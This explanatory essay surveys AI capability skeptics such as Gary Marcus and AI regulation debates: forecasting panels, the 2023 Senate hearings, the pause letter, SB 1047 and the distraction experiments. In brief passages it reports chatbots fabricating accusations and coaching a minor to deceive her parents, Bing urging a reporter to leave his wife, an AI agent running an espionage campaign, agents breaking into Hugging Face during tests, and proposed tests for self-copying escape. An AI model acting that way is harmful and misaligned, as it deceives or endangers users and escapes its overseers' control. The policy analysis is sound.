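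The most recent evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which answered its eighth set of questions in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panel members will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The demanding definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Experts were forecasting their colleagues' future opinions, which may lag behind the technology.

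This round included no published question about extinction, but the panel did say whether AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be good or bad. The institute asked members of the public too, and on this measure the pattern in Field's table is reversed:

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2028 | 2030 | 2037 |
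| Share expecting a positive overall effect | 69.8% | 57.5% | 42.0% |

The people who expected the slowest progress were the least positive about AI. They may have been thinking more about jobs, schools and friendships than about catastrophe, and the public differs from experts in many other ways. But if the professions in Field's survey proved that doubting AI progress makes people less worried, these groups would equally prove that it makes people more pessimistic.

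Even a strong correlation among individuals between expecting AGI late and worrying little would not show that the first causes the second. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that their skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption could produce both beliefs, since someone who holds it will expect AGI to take a long time and any danger to build up gradually enough for people to respond. Low concern could also lead to late dates, because a person who finds extinction absurd may become suspicious of any forecast that seems to lead there. In Field's survey, 42 percent agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", but this statement combines the date and the lack of worry, so the responses cannot help to separate them.

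### The question to ask

These surveys lack a conditional question about deep learning. Researchers could ask respondents for the probability that AI will kill at least one percent of humanity by 2060, and then ask what their estimate would be if they learned that deep learning alone will produce AGI by 2060, and if they learned that it will not.

Someone who is calm because they doubt deep learning should give a much higher estimate in the first case. If a skeptic's estimate is 1 percent in both cases, something other than that doubt keeps it low. A third version of the question, in which no method produces AGI by 2060, would separate doubt about deep learning from doubt about AGI in general. Suppose a respondent starts at 6 percent, drops to 5 percent on learning that deep learning alone will fail, and drops to 2 percent on learning that every method will. Doubt about deep learning then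 removes only one point of that person's concern, the possibility of other methods accounts for three, and the remaining two are unrelated to AGI.

People can be wrong about what would change their minds, so their answers would need to be checked against how their views later change. The institute could do this with its standing panel, since it asks the same people some questions more than once. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times raised their expectations of AI's overall impact. If the institute had also asked them about catastrophe both times, it could have checked whether the people who raised their expectations most had become more worried than the rest.

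## The Senate hearing of May 2023

People who disagree about where deep learning is heading may still want the same laws. In 2023, a United States Senate subcommittee heard requests from both sides. In May, Marcus argued for urgent action because of the faults of existing systems. In July, three witnesses who feared much more capable systems testified.

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the first hearing on 16 May. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was the ranking member, the minority party's most senior member. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal began by playing a short speech in what seemed to be his own voice. Software trained on his speeches had imitated the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. He asked what would have happened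 if the same voice had endorsed Ukraine's surrender.

The witnesses were Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

### Urgency without superintelligence

Marcus told the senators that AGI was not close and might take 50 years. His reasons for acting immediately came from systems already in use. In his opening remarks, which TIME published as *In the Rush to AI, We Can’t Afford to Trust Big Tech*, he described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, citing a Washington Post article that did not exist. Another chatbot, available to millions of children, had advised a user who claimed to be 13 on how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. He also warned about bad medical advice, and his written testimony included a fake news story written by GPT-4.

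He thought such falsehoods would also make true things easier to deny. A lawyer had told him that defendants were starting to claim that plaintiffs had made up legitimate evidence.

Marcus also feared that chatbots would change people's opinions without anyone noticing, or even intending it. The direction of the change would depend on the training data, which OpenAI had not disclosed for GPT-4. He cited an experiment in which an opinionated language model had shifted its users' views, and told the senators that the study had not yet gone through peer review.

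Marcus's last example was Auto-GPT, which outside programmers had built within weeks of OpenAI connecting ChatGPT to other software. It could use the internet and write code with little supervision. In an appendix to his testimony, he called one such agent ineffective for now but a reason to wonder about later versions. This was the closest he came to basing an argument on what future AI could do. An AI agent did most of the work in the espionage campaign of 2025, which suggests he was right to wonder about later versions.

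He described the situation as a "perfect storm" of corporate irresponsibility, widespread deployment, weak regulation and inherent unreliability. Only unreliability is a property of the technology. An unreliable model harms few people if it stays in a laboratory, so Congress could reduce the danger by controlling deployment, without waiting for scientists to make the models reliable or agree on when AGI will arrive.

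Most of his evidence was single cases, which show that a harm is possible but not how often it happens. His broadest claim, that AI threatened democracy, had the least support, and the elections of 2024 did little to confirm it. He was more careful about the size of the danger, telling TechCrunch that week that current AI was a serious risk to democracy but was "not going to annihilate all humans".

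The behaviour of companies had alarmed Marcus as much as the behaviour of their products. He had expected Microsoft's Bing chatbot to make things up, but he had thought Microsoft would withdraw it once it began urging a reporter to leave his wife, since Microsoft and Meta had withdrawn earlier chatbots that misbehaved. Microsoft kept it running. Marcus said this was his wake-up call, and that in mid-February he had mostly stopped writing about technical questions to work on policy.

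### Altman's worst fear

Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. Altman talked only about jobs in his reply and said he expected the new ones to be better.

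Marcus said he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what it was. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman said his worst fear was that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. He said that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong".

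Altman's answer was vague enough to cover anything from rigged elections to extinction, and no senator asked him to be more specific. Marcus, who thought superintelligence was remote, was the one who had tried to get the fear of it discussed. He later told the senators that Altman's sincerity was obvious to anyone sitting next to him, but he abandoned that judgement when he broke with Altman.

### Three sets of proposals

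John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three specific rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day".

Marcus wanted a safety review, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, before any product reached about 100 million people. He also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and more money for safety research, including work on AI that can reason about its own conduct.

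Altman proposed an agency that would license any project above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as one of whether they could copy themselves and escape onto other computers. Independent auditors would check the results.

Montgomery asked that companies disclose their training data and how their models perform, and that Congress define the most dangerous uses of AI. IBM called its approach "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. A company using AI in a high-risk area would have to assess the system's effects, including any bias, and consumers would always know when they were dealing with a machine.

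Marcus and Altman both wanted a new agency, but they wanted it to cover different systems. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 did not need a licensing scheme and that he wanted one for models approaching AGI. Marcus was mainly worried about the number of users, so his rule would have regulators review even a weak chatbot before it reached 100 million people. Altman's rule would cover a powerful model that a company kept for its own staff, which might escape review under Marcus's.

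The two rules would sometimes cover the same model. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman for examples of capabilities that should require a licence, Altman named the ability to change people's beliefs and to help create new biological agents. Manipulation was also one of Marcus's main worries, and the models that beat champion debaters at persuasion in 2026 would probably fall under both rules.

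Montgomery thought a new agency was unnecessary because existing regulators could act against known harms immediately. A bank that discriminates in lending is already responsible, whether a person or a program made the decision. Hirono objected that the same model can write a joke or help commit election fraud, so rules based on use would be hard to apply to it. Her objection is stronger for general chatbots than for a program that a bank buys to assess loans.

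Hawley doubted that any agency would work, because he thought companies usually end up controlling the agencies that supervise them. He preferred to let people who had been harmed sue. Marcus replied that lawsuits could take a decade or more and, when Hawley asked, said this was in some ways slower than Congress. But he also worried about companies' influence over regulators. He warned that large companies might welcome rules so burdensome that only they could comply, even if the rules made nothing safer. This was awkward because Altman, the head of a leading AI company, was asking for licences at the same hearing, although he also said that the burden should fall on companies like his and spare small ones.

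### How Marcus's review would work

Marcus gave more detail in June in his written answers to the senators' follow-up questions, *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023). He proposed that a company planning a large release should submit a safety case, a documented argument that the product is safe enough to use. Outside experts would examine it and could demand more data or further safeguards. Small releases for research would need little more than registration. After release, auditors would look for problems such as bias and medical misinformation.

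He also wanted generative AI systems to put watermarks, or hidden identifying marks, in their output so that courcould trace harm to a company. Companies would be liable even for indirect harm, such as when criminals used their tools to run large numbers of bots. He wanted to protect artists and writers by requiring developers to get permission before training on copyrighted work. After perhaps three years, developers would lose access to such work altogether if their systems could not identify and pay the people whose work the systems drew on.

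One proposal depended on his view of deep learning. He asked the government to fund AI that could reason about human values, because he thought generative AI was poorly suited to this. Someone who expects language models to learn to do this would have less reason to fund another method, but could accept all his other proposals.

The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a drug has a fixed formula and a stated purpose, whereas a developer can change a chatbot every week and people use it for almost anything. But a trial could still reveal common problems. Marcus suggested at the hearing that companies might release a product to one million or ten million people before offering it to 100 million. If a chatbot's advice seriously injured one user in a million, a trial with a million users would have about a 63 percent chance of including at least one injury, and a trial with ten million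 would almost certainly include some. Without a trial, a release to 100 million people would injure about 100.

This works for accidents that happen independently and that people report, but it works badly for misuse, where a single user could cause the catastrophe. A terrorist who needs a model's help only once might be among the first ten million users, so reviewers have to assess that danger with tests done before anyone outside the company gets access.

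### The hearing in July

On 25 July the subcommittee heard from Russell, Bengio and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. All three had signed the statement on extinction that Marcus had declined to sign. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* was meant to record a handful of remarks about existential risk, but its compiler was surprised by how much of the hearing concerned the subject.

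Bengio warned that human-level AI might arrive within two decades, or even a few years. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. That danger would not require general intelligence, so his warning also contradicts the premise that only AGI could cause a catastrophe. The laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 found no clear evidence that they gave complete beginners this ability, but it did not test people with training.

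Like Marcus, Russell doubted that scaling would be enough. He told the senators about research in his group showing that an average player could beat supposedly superhuman Go programs with an unusual but legal style of play. He concluded that the apparent superiority of deep learning systems may sometimes be an illusion. But he feared that language models pick up human goals by imitating human writing, and that nobody can find out what those goals are. He thought continuing towards AGI with so little understanding would probably create unacceptable risks.

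His proposals began with present harms, including disinformation, and he wanted people to have an absolute right to know whether they were dealing with a machine. Senator Richard Blumenthal also continued to raise the subject of elections, and asked the witnesses about immediate threats to election integrity, according to his *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*.

### Where the remedies overlapped

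Marcus, Altman and Russell all wanted a new federal agency, outside scrutiny and some form of international coordination, but the details differed:

| | Marcus | Altman | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what needs a licence | Deployed generative AI systems | Projects above a capability threshold | Companies that provide AI |
| What must happen before release | Experts accept that benefits outweigh risks | The model passes tests for dangerous abilities | The provider shows that the system meets safety requirements |
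| Penalty after release | Recall | Loss of the licence | Removal from the market, perhaps with fines |
| Model for international work | CERN, the particle physics laboratory | The International Atomic Energy Agency | A coordinating body, with something like CERN for research |

Russell explained how a rule about present behaviour could also reduce later dangers. If regulators withdrew any system that defamed people or broke into other computers, developers would have to learn how to predict and control their systems. That knowledge would be useful now and more useful if the systems became far more powerful.

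An agency could also serve people with different forecasts because it could change its rules. Russell pointed out that the European Union had needed to add a whole section on language models to its AI Act because legislators had not considered them when drafting it. An agency that began with medical advice and fraud could turn to self-copying systems if they appeared, and its earlier work would be worthwhile even if they never did. To adapt in this way, the agency would need enough staff who understand the technology. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor, warned that companies would otherwise "run circles around" it.

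Agreement becomes harder as remedies become more burdensome. Somebody who thinks AGI is remote will support a rule if present harms justify the burden. They easily justify licences if these are as light as Russell suggested. He noted that an American restaurant needs about ten permits, yet some 50,000 new restaurants open every year. Present harms such as false accusations and bad medical advice would make a much weaker case for a long halt to training. When asked about the pause letter he had signed, Marcus said that he wanted to hold back deployment until companies had good safety cases, but that research should continue.

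Some remedies make sense mainly to people who fear loss of control. Russell wanted the government to register powerful hardware and perhaps large training runs, and to require providers to show that they could shut down a system and all its copies. He also suggested that computer chips might eventually run only software that came with a proof of its safety, though he admitted this would be a huge undertaking. Marcus's copyright rules, by contrast, would protect artists but do little to control a dangerous machine.

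The most important gap in Marcus's plan is the period before release. The agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 during OpenAI's own tests, when a review triggered by 100 million users would not have applied. Altman's proposal covered this period, because he suggested licences for developing powerful models as well as releasing them. Someone who expects only mediocre AI could still support such a rule, since the break-in did not require general intelligence.

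### What Congress did

Blumenthal and Hawley published a plan for legislation in September 2023 that included an independent body to license advanced AI, but Congress did not enact it. President Biden issued an executive order that October requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The subcommittee was still gathering evidence in September 2024, and *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records former employees of OpenAI and Google among its witnesses. Federal law still allows a company to release a model to 100 million people without an outside safety review, the practice Marcus had most wanted to stop.

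## Alliances and breaks with the AI safety and AI ethics camps

People who wanted governments to regulate AI in 2023 mostly belonged to one of two loose groups. Members of the AI safety camp, such as Yudkowsky, Russell and Tegmark, stress the risk of catastrophe or extinction. Members of the AI ethics camp stress present harms such as bias, exploited workers and concentrated power. Its best-known members include the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender.

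A capability skeptic who wants regulation, such as Gary Marcus, fits neither camp. Marcus shares the safety camp's urgency but rejects its common forecast that superintelligence is near. He also shares the ethics camp's low opinion of language models, but many of its members distrust all talk of extinction, and he has campaigned alongside people who expect it.

In his reply to the journalist Casey Newton, Marcus explained why his doubts did not make the danger from AI less urgent. He would bet a lot on language models reaching diminishing returns, but not "the entire species". He thought even a 5 percent chance of being wrong was reason to start preparing immediately, because a global treaty tends to take a decade.

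### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over all jobs, or eventually outnumber and replace humans. It also called for a new regulator, watermarks, audits and liability for harm caused by AI. By early May 2023 it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Bengio, Russell, Musk and Marcus.

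Marcus signed the pause letter because he was worried about mediocre AI and its misuse, not the self-improving machines that some other signatories feared, as NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) noted. When a colleague asked whether the letter would create "unjustified fears of imminent AGI", Marcus replied that criticising people for focusing on the wrong risks helped nobody, and that "we need all hands on deck". He pointed out that doctors still work on sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer. He also called language models a dress rehearsal for later systems that might be harder to control, which is close to the safety camp's reasoning.

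The proposed pause would not have addressed his worries very well. Criminals could already use GPT-4, and a halt to training larger models would not have changed that. At best, it would have given governments time to write rules for GPT-4. Laboratories largely ignored the request, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025).

The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (not the Melanie Mitchell of the Munk Debate). They argued that language models string together likely words without reference to meaning, so they doubted the technology at least as much as Marcus did. But they rejected the letter in a reply published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded.

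In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to the open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. They agreed with the signatories about watermarks, and about not leaving decisions to unelected technology leaders. They objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds." In their view, such language leads people to trust machines too much and to blame the machines for what their builders do. They said the signatories had ignored exploited workers, stolen data, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and migrants, to have a say.

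Their complaint goes slightly too far, since the letter's signatories asked about propaganda and demanded liability. But the signatories did not mention exploited workers or stolen data.

The critics also questioned whose interests the letter served. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that its priorities benefited the institute's supporters. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. The donation is a good reason to scrutinize the institute's priorities, but it does not explain why Marcus or Bengio signed. PC Gamer also mentions that some signatures were fake, including one in LeCun's name.

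### Two shorter statements

In May 2023 Altman, Hinton, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed the one-sentence statement on extinction from AI. They placed the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Marcus declined to sign, and LeCun did not sign either.

People can sign a long letter with many demands, like the one in March, for different reasons. The May statement included no law or policy that Marcus could have supported despite his doubts about extinction.

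In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a third text, whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, as The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported. So did Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The institute later counted more than 134,000 signatures. Tegmark, its president, wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that he had invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign and that none had.

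| Text | Main request | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Halt training beyond GPT-4 for six months | Marcus, Bengio, Russell, Musk | LeCun |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make extinction risk a global priority | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Marcus, LeCun |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until safe and publicly supported | Hinton, Bengio | Altman, Amodei, Musk |

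Altman and Amodei endorsed the statement that committed them to nothing, but not the one calling for a ban that would have stopped their companies from pursuing superintelligence. A capability skeptic, who thinks language models can't lead to superintelligence, could readily sign the call for a ban because it would stop hardly any current work, or refuse because it would leave current products untouched. Either decision would therefore reveal little about how dangerous the skeptic thinks AI is.

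### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over disasters such as mass deaths. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it. Marcus did too, even after legislators weakened it, though he thought it would not be nearly enough. LeCun opposed it because he thought governments should regulate uses of AI rather than research.

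Marcus had doubts about language models similar to LeCun's, but he sided against LeCun and with Bengio, whose forecasts differed from his own. The three split over whether to trust companies to act safely without a law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports his argument that a law aimed at the largest models would overlook smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive. He also feared burdening the state's AI companies. The ethics camp could accept his first reason, since a small program that screens job applicants can discriminate as badly as a large one. It has little sympathy for the second.

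### Altman and LeCun

In April 2022, Altman mocked Marcus on Twitter by wishing for the confidence of "a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Marcus nevertheless vouched for Altman's sincerity when they testified together at the Senate hearing in 2023.

He took this back in the Guardian in August 2024, writing that Altman had probably played him and the senators. Altman had told them that he had no equity in OpenAI, but had not mentioned an indirect stake through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. The same month, OpenAI came out against SB 1047, although Altman had asked Congress for licences.

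The quarrel continued over military contracts. Marcus wrote in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026) that Amodei had refused to let the American government use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. Altman, he wrote, had then signed a "weak, loophole-laden contract" with Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Amodei's forecasts are far more alarming than Altman's or Marcus's, but Marcus sided with him because the dispute was about how a company should behave.

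Marcus's dispute with LeCun was partly about credit. In 2018 LeCun wrote that Marcus had never made a valuable recommendation. Four years later Marcus complained that LeCun was presenting several criticisms of deep learning as new, though Marcus had been making them for years. They also disagreed about AI's dangers. In his reply to Newton, Marcus said that AI skeptics tend to document risks and to criticise people such as LeCun who play them down.

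### Who benefits from warnings of extinction

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about 10 percent. Amodei publicly agreed, according to *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026). Many critics of the industry dismissed Coxon at once, but Marcus did not, at least at first. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying that Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but gave a "disconcerting (and plausible)" account of the thinking inside two leading laboratories.

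On 10 September, in the essay where he told the television presenter Anderson Cooper not to worry, Marcus defended Coxon against false or unsupported attacks. Some people had lied about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Others had called him a Democratic operative, or an entry-level employee even though he had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

Marcus made his harshest attack on the safety camp in the same essay. He argued that a decade of "Doomer" talk had mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors responded to each new warning by putting in billions more. He added that the safety research these campaigners had sponsored had not produced a working solution to the core problem. He listed the pause letter, which he had signed, among their publicity successes.

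He had argued much of this in March. He wrote that campaigners who proclaimed that language models would soon transform the world gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the models were vital to the nation. The melodrama, he argued, also drew attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography. His colleague had raised a very similar objection in 2023, and he had brushed it aside. He still wanted to work with the safety camp to prepare for the future, and thought that even 10 to 20 years would not be a long time.

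Others were more suspicious of the warnings. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic writing for the news site Zeteo, questioned whether people in the industry were the most trustworthy sources on where the technology was heading. Bender complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to Prospect, which quotes her, journalists believe industry insiders, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Bender wants many kinds of expertise to counter the companies' power.

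Bender's criticism is fair when applied to newspapers that treat a researcher's guess of 10 percent as a measurement. Someone who trains neural networks may know little about epidemics, war or how governments respond to emergencies. But the criticism does not show that the guess is wrong, and people outside the companies make similar guesses. Prospect reports that Hinton, who left Google in 2023, called an estimate above 10 percent "not unreasonable".

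Critics had suggested that companies warn of extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to get laws that only large companies could satisfy. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. Several people also gave up a great deal of money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

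One of his figures is less representative than he suggests. He cites Grace and colleagues' survey for the claim that over half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similar outcome. That was the highest result from several versions of the question, and the median answer to another version was only 5 percent. Still, most of the respondents had no company to promote, so the survey is evidence against the idea that fears about AI are a corporate plot.

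The warnings would also be strange advertising. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) compares the companies to a salesman who says his microwave oven will leave its owners unable to work and might destroy the human race.

These are good answers to anyone who thinks the warnings are insincere, but Marcus accepts that many of the people giving them are sincere. He objects to the consequences, and some of Alexander's evidence supports that objection. Ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and Amodei founded Anthropic with colleagues who thought OpenAI was neglecting safety. If fear of AI led people to found two of the leading companies, it helped create the present race. Other companies might have built similar models anyway, so nobody can say how much difference that fear made.

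Marcus has much less support for his claim about investors. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. An impressive new model attracts investment and frightens people, so warnings and funding would rise together even if investors ignored the warnings. To test whether warnings themselves attract investment, someone would have to find warnings that came without a new product and check whether funding rose afterward.

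### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

A Nature editorial made the complaint about distraction in June 2023, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the pause letter, replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His principle justifies giving the risk of extinction some attention, but does not settle how much, or whether that attention comes at the expense of something else.

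Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. A control group read no headlines, and everyone else read five, with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

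Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. As expected, headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If such headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen:

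| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the first or second experiment | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first rise, of 0.18, was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the distraction claim, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The figures for that experiment imply a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points for the true effect on impact, so any such distraction was probably small. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

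*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes more cautiously told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

Her caution is right, because a participant can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, while newspapers have limited space, senators have limited time, and foundations have limited money. The experiments also measured the effect of reading five headlines once, not years of coverage. They could not show whether companies use talk of extinction when they lobby against rules on bias or copyright, or whether such talk changes foundations' choices about which research to fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction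 between what individuals worry about and how institutions set their agendas.

Some evidence from institutions bears on whether talk of extinction distracts from AI's other harms. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, point out that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes while vetoing the one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Public interest in AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread. But both might have grown faster without that talk, so this evidence rules out only a large and obvious distraction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be trade-offs. For example, somebody worried about bias might prioritise cleaning up training data, which somebody worried about extinction might consider ineffective.

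### The same rules for different reasons

After Coxon resigned, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for companies to coordinate and slow AI progress, which they called pacing the frontier. Many skeptics distrusted the offer. According to Alexander, the most popular theory was that a few large companies wanted the government to ban everyone else. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert quoted in Prospect, warned that rules built around a "future fantasy" lose sight of where the real power lies. Marcus argued in October that the industry could not be left to regulate itself, though he has wanted much of what a slowdown could provide, above all time to prepare.

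The theory about large companies may be right even if the warnings are sincere, since a rule can protect both the public and the profits of the companies that wrote it. The terms of a slowdown would be better evidence than anyone's motives. If outside inspectors could halt work at the largest companies, those companies would be giving something up. A voluntary agreement to police themselves would require little of them and would not help the artists and gig workers on whose behalf Gebru and Bender wrote.

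People who support the same rule for different reasons may also come to disagree about it when the facts change. If language models stopped improving, the safety camp would have less reason to support a pause on training, but Marcus would still worry about criminals using the existing models. If the models became reliable and much more powerful, Marcus would worry less about accidents caused by mediocre AI, but Yudkowsky would be more alarmed.

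The pause letter's signatories, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", and Marcus all want companies to be liable for the harm their systems cause. A limit on the computing power used in training would divide them, because it would do nothing about a small program that rejects job applicants unfairly. Disclosure of training data would help artists whose work companies had taken, but it would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Liability works well against fraud or bad medical advice, because victims can sue, but badly against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. The safety camp therefore also needs inspections before and during training, and people who consider extinction a fantasy have much less reason to fight for those.
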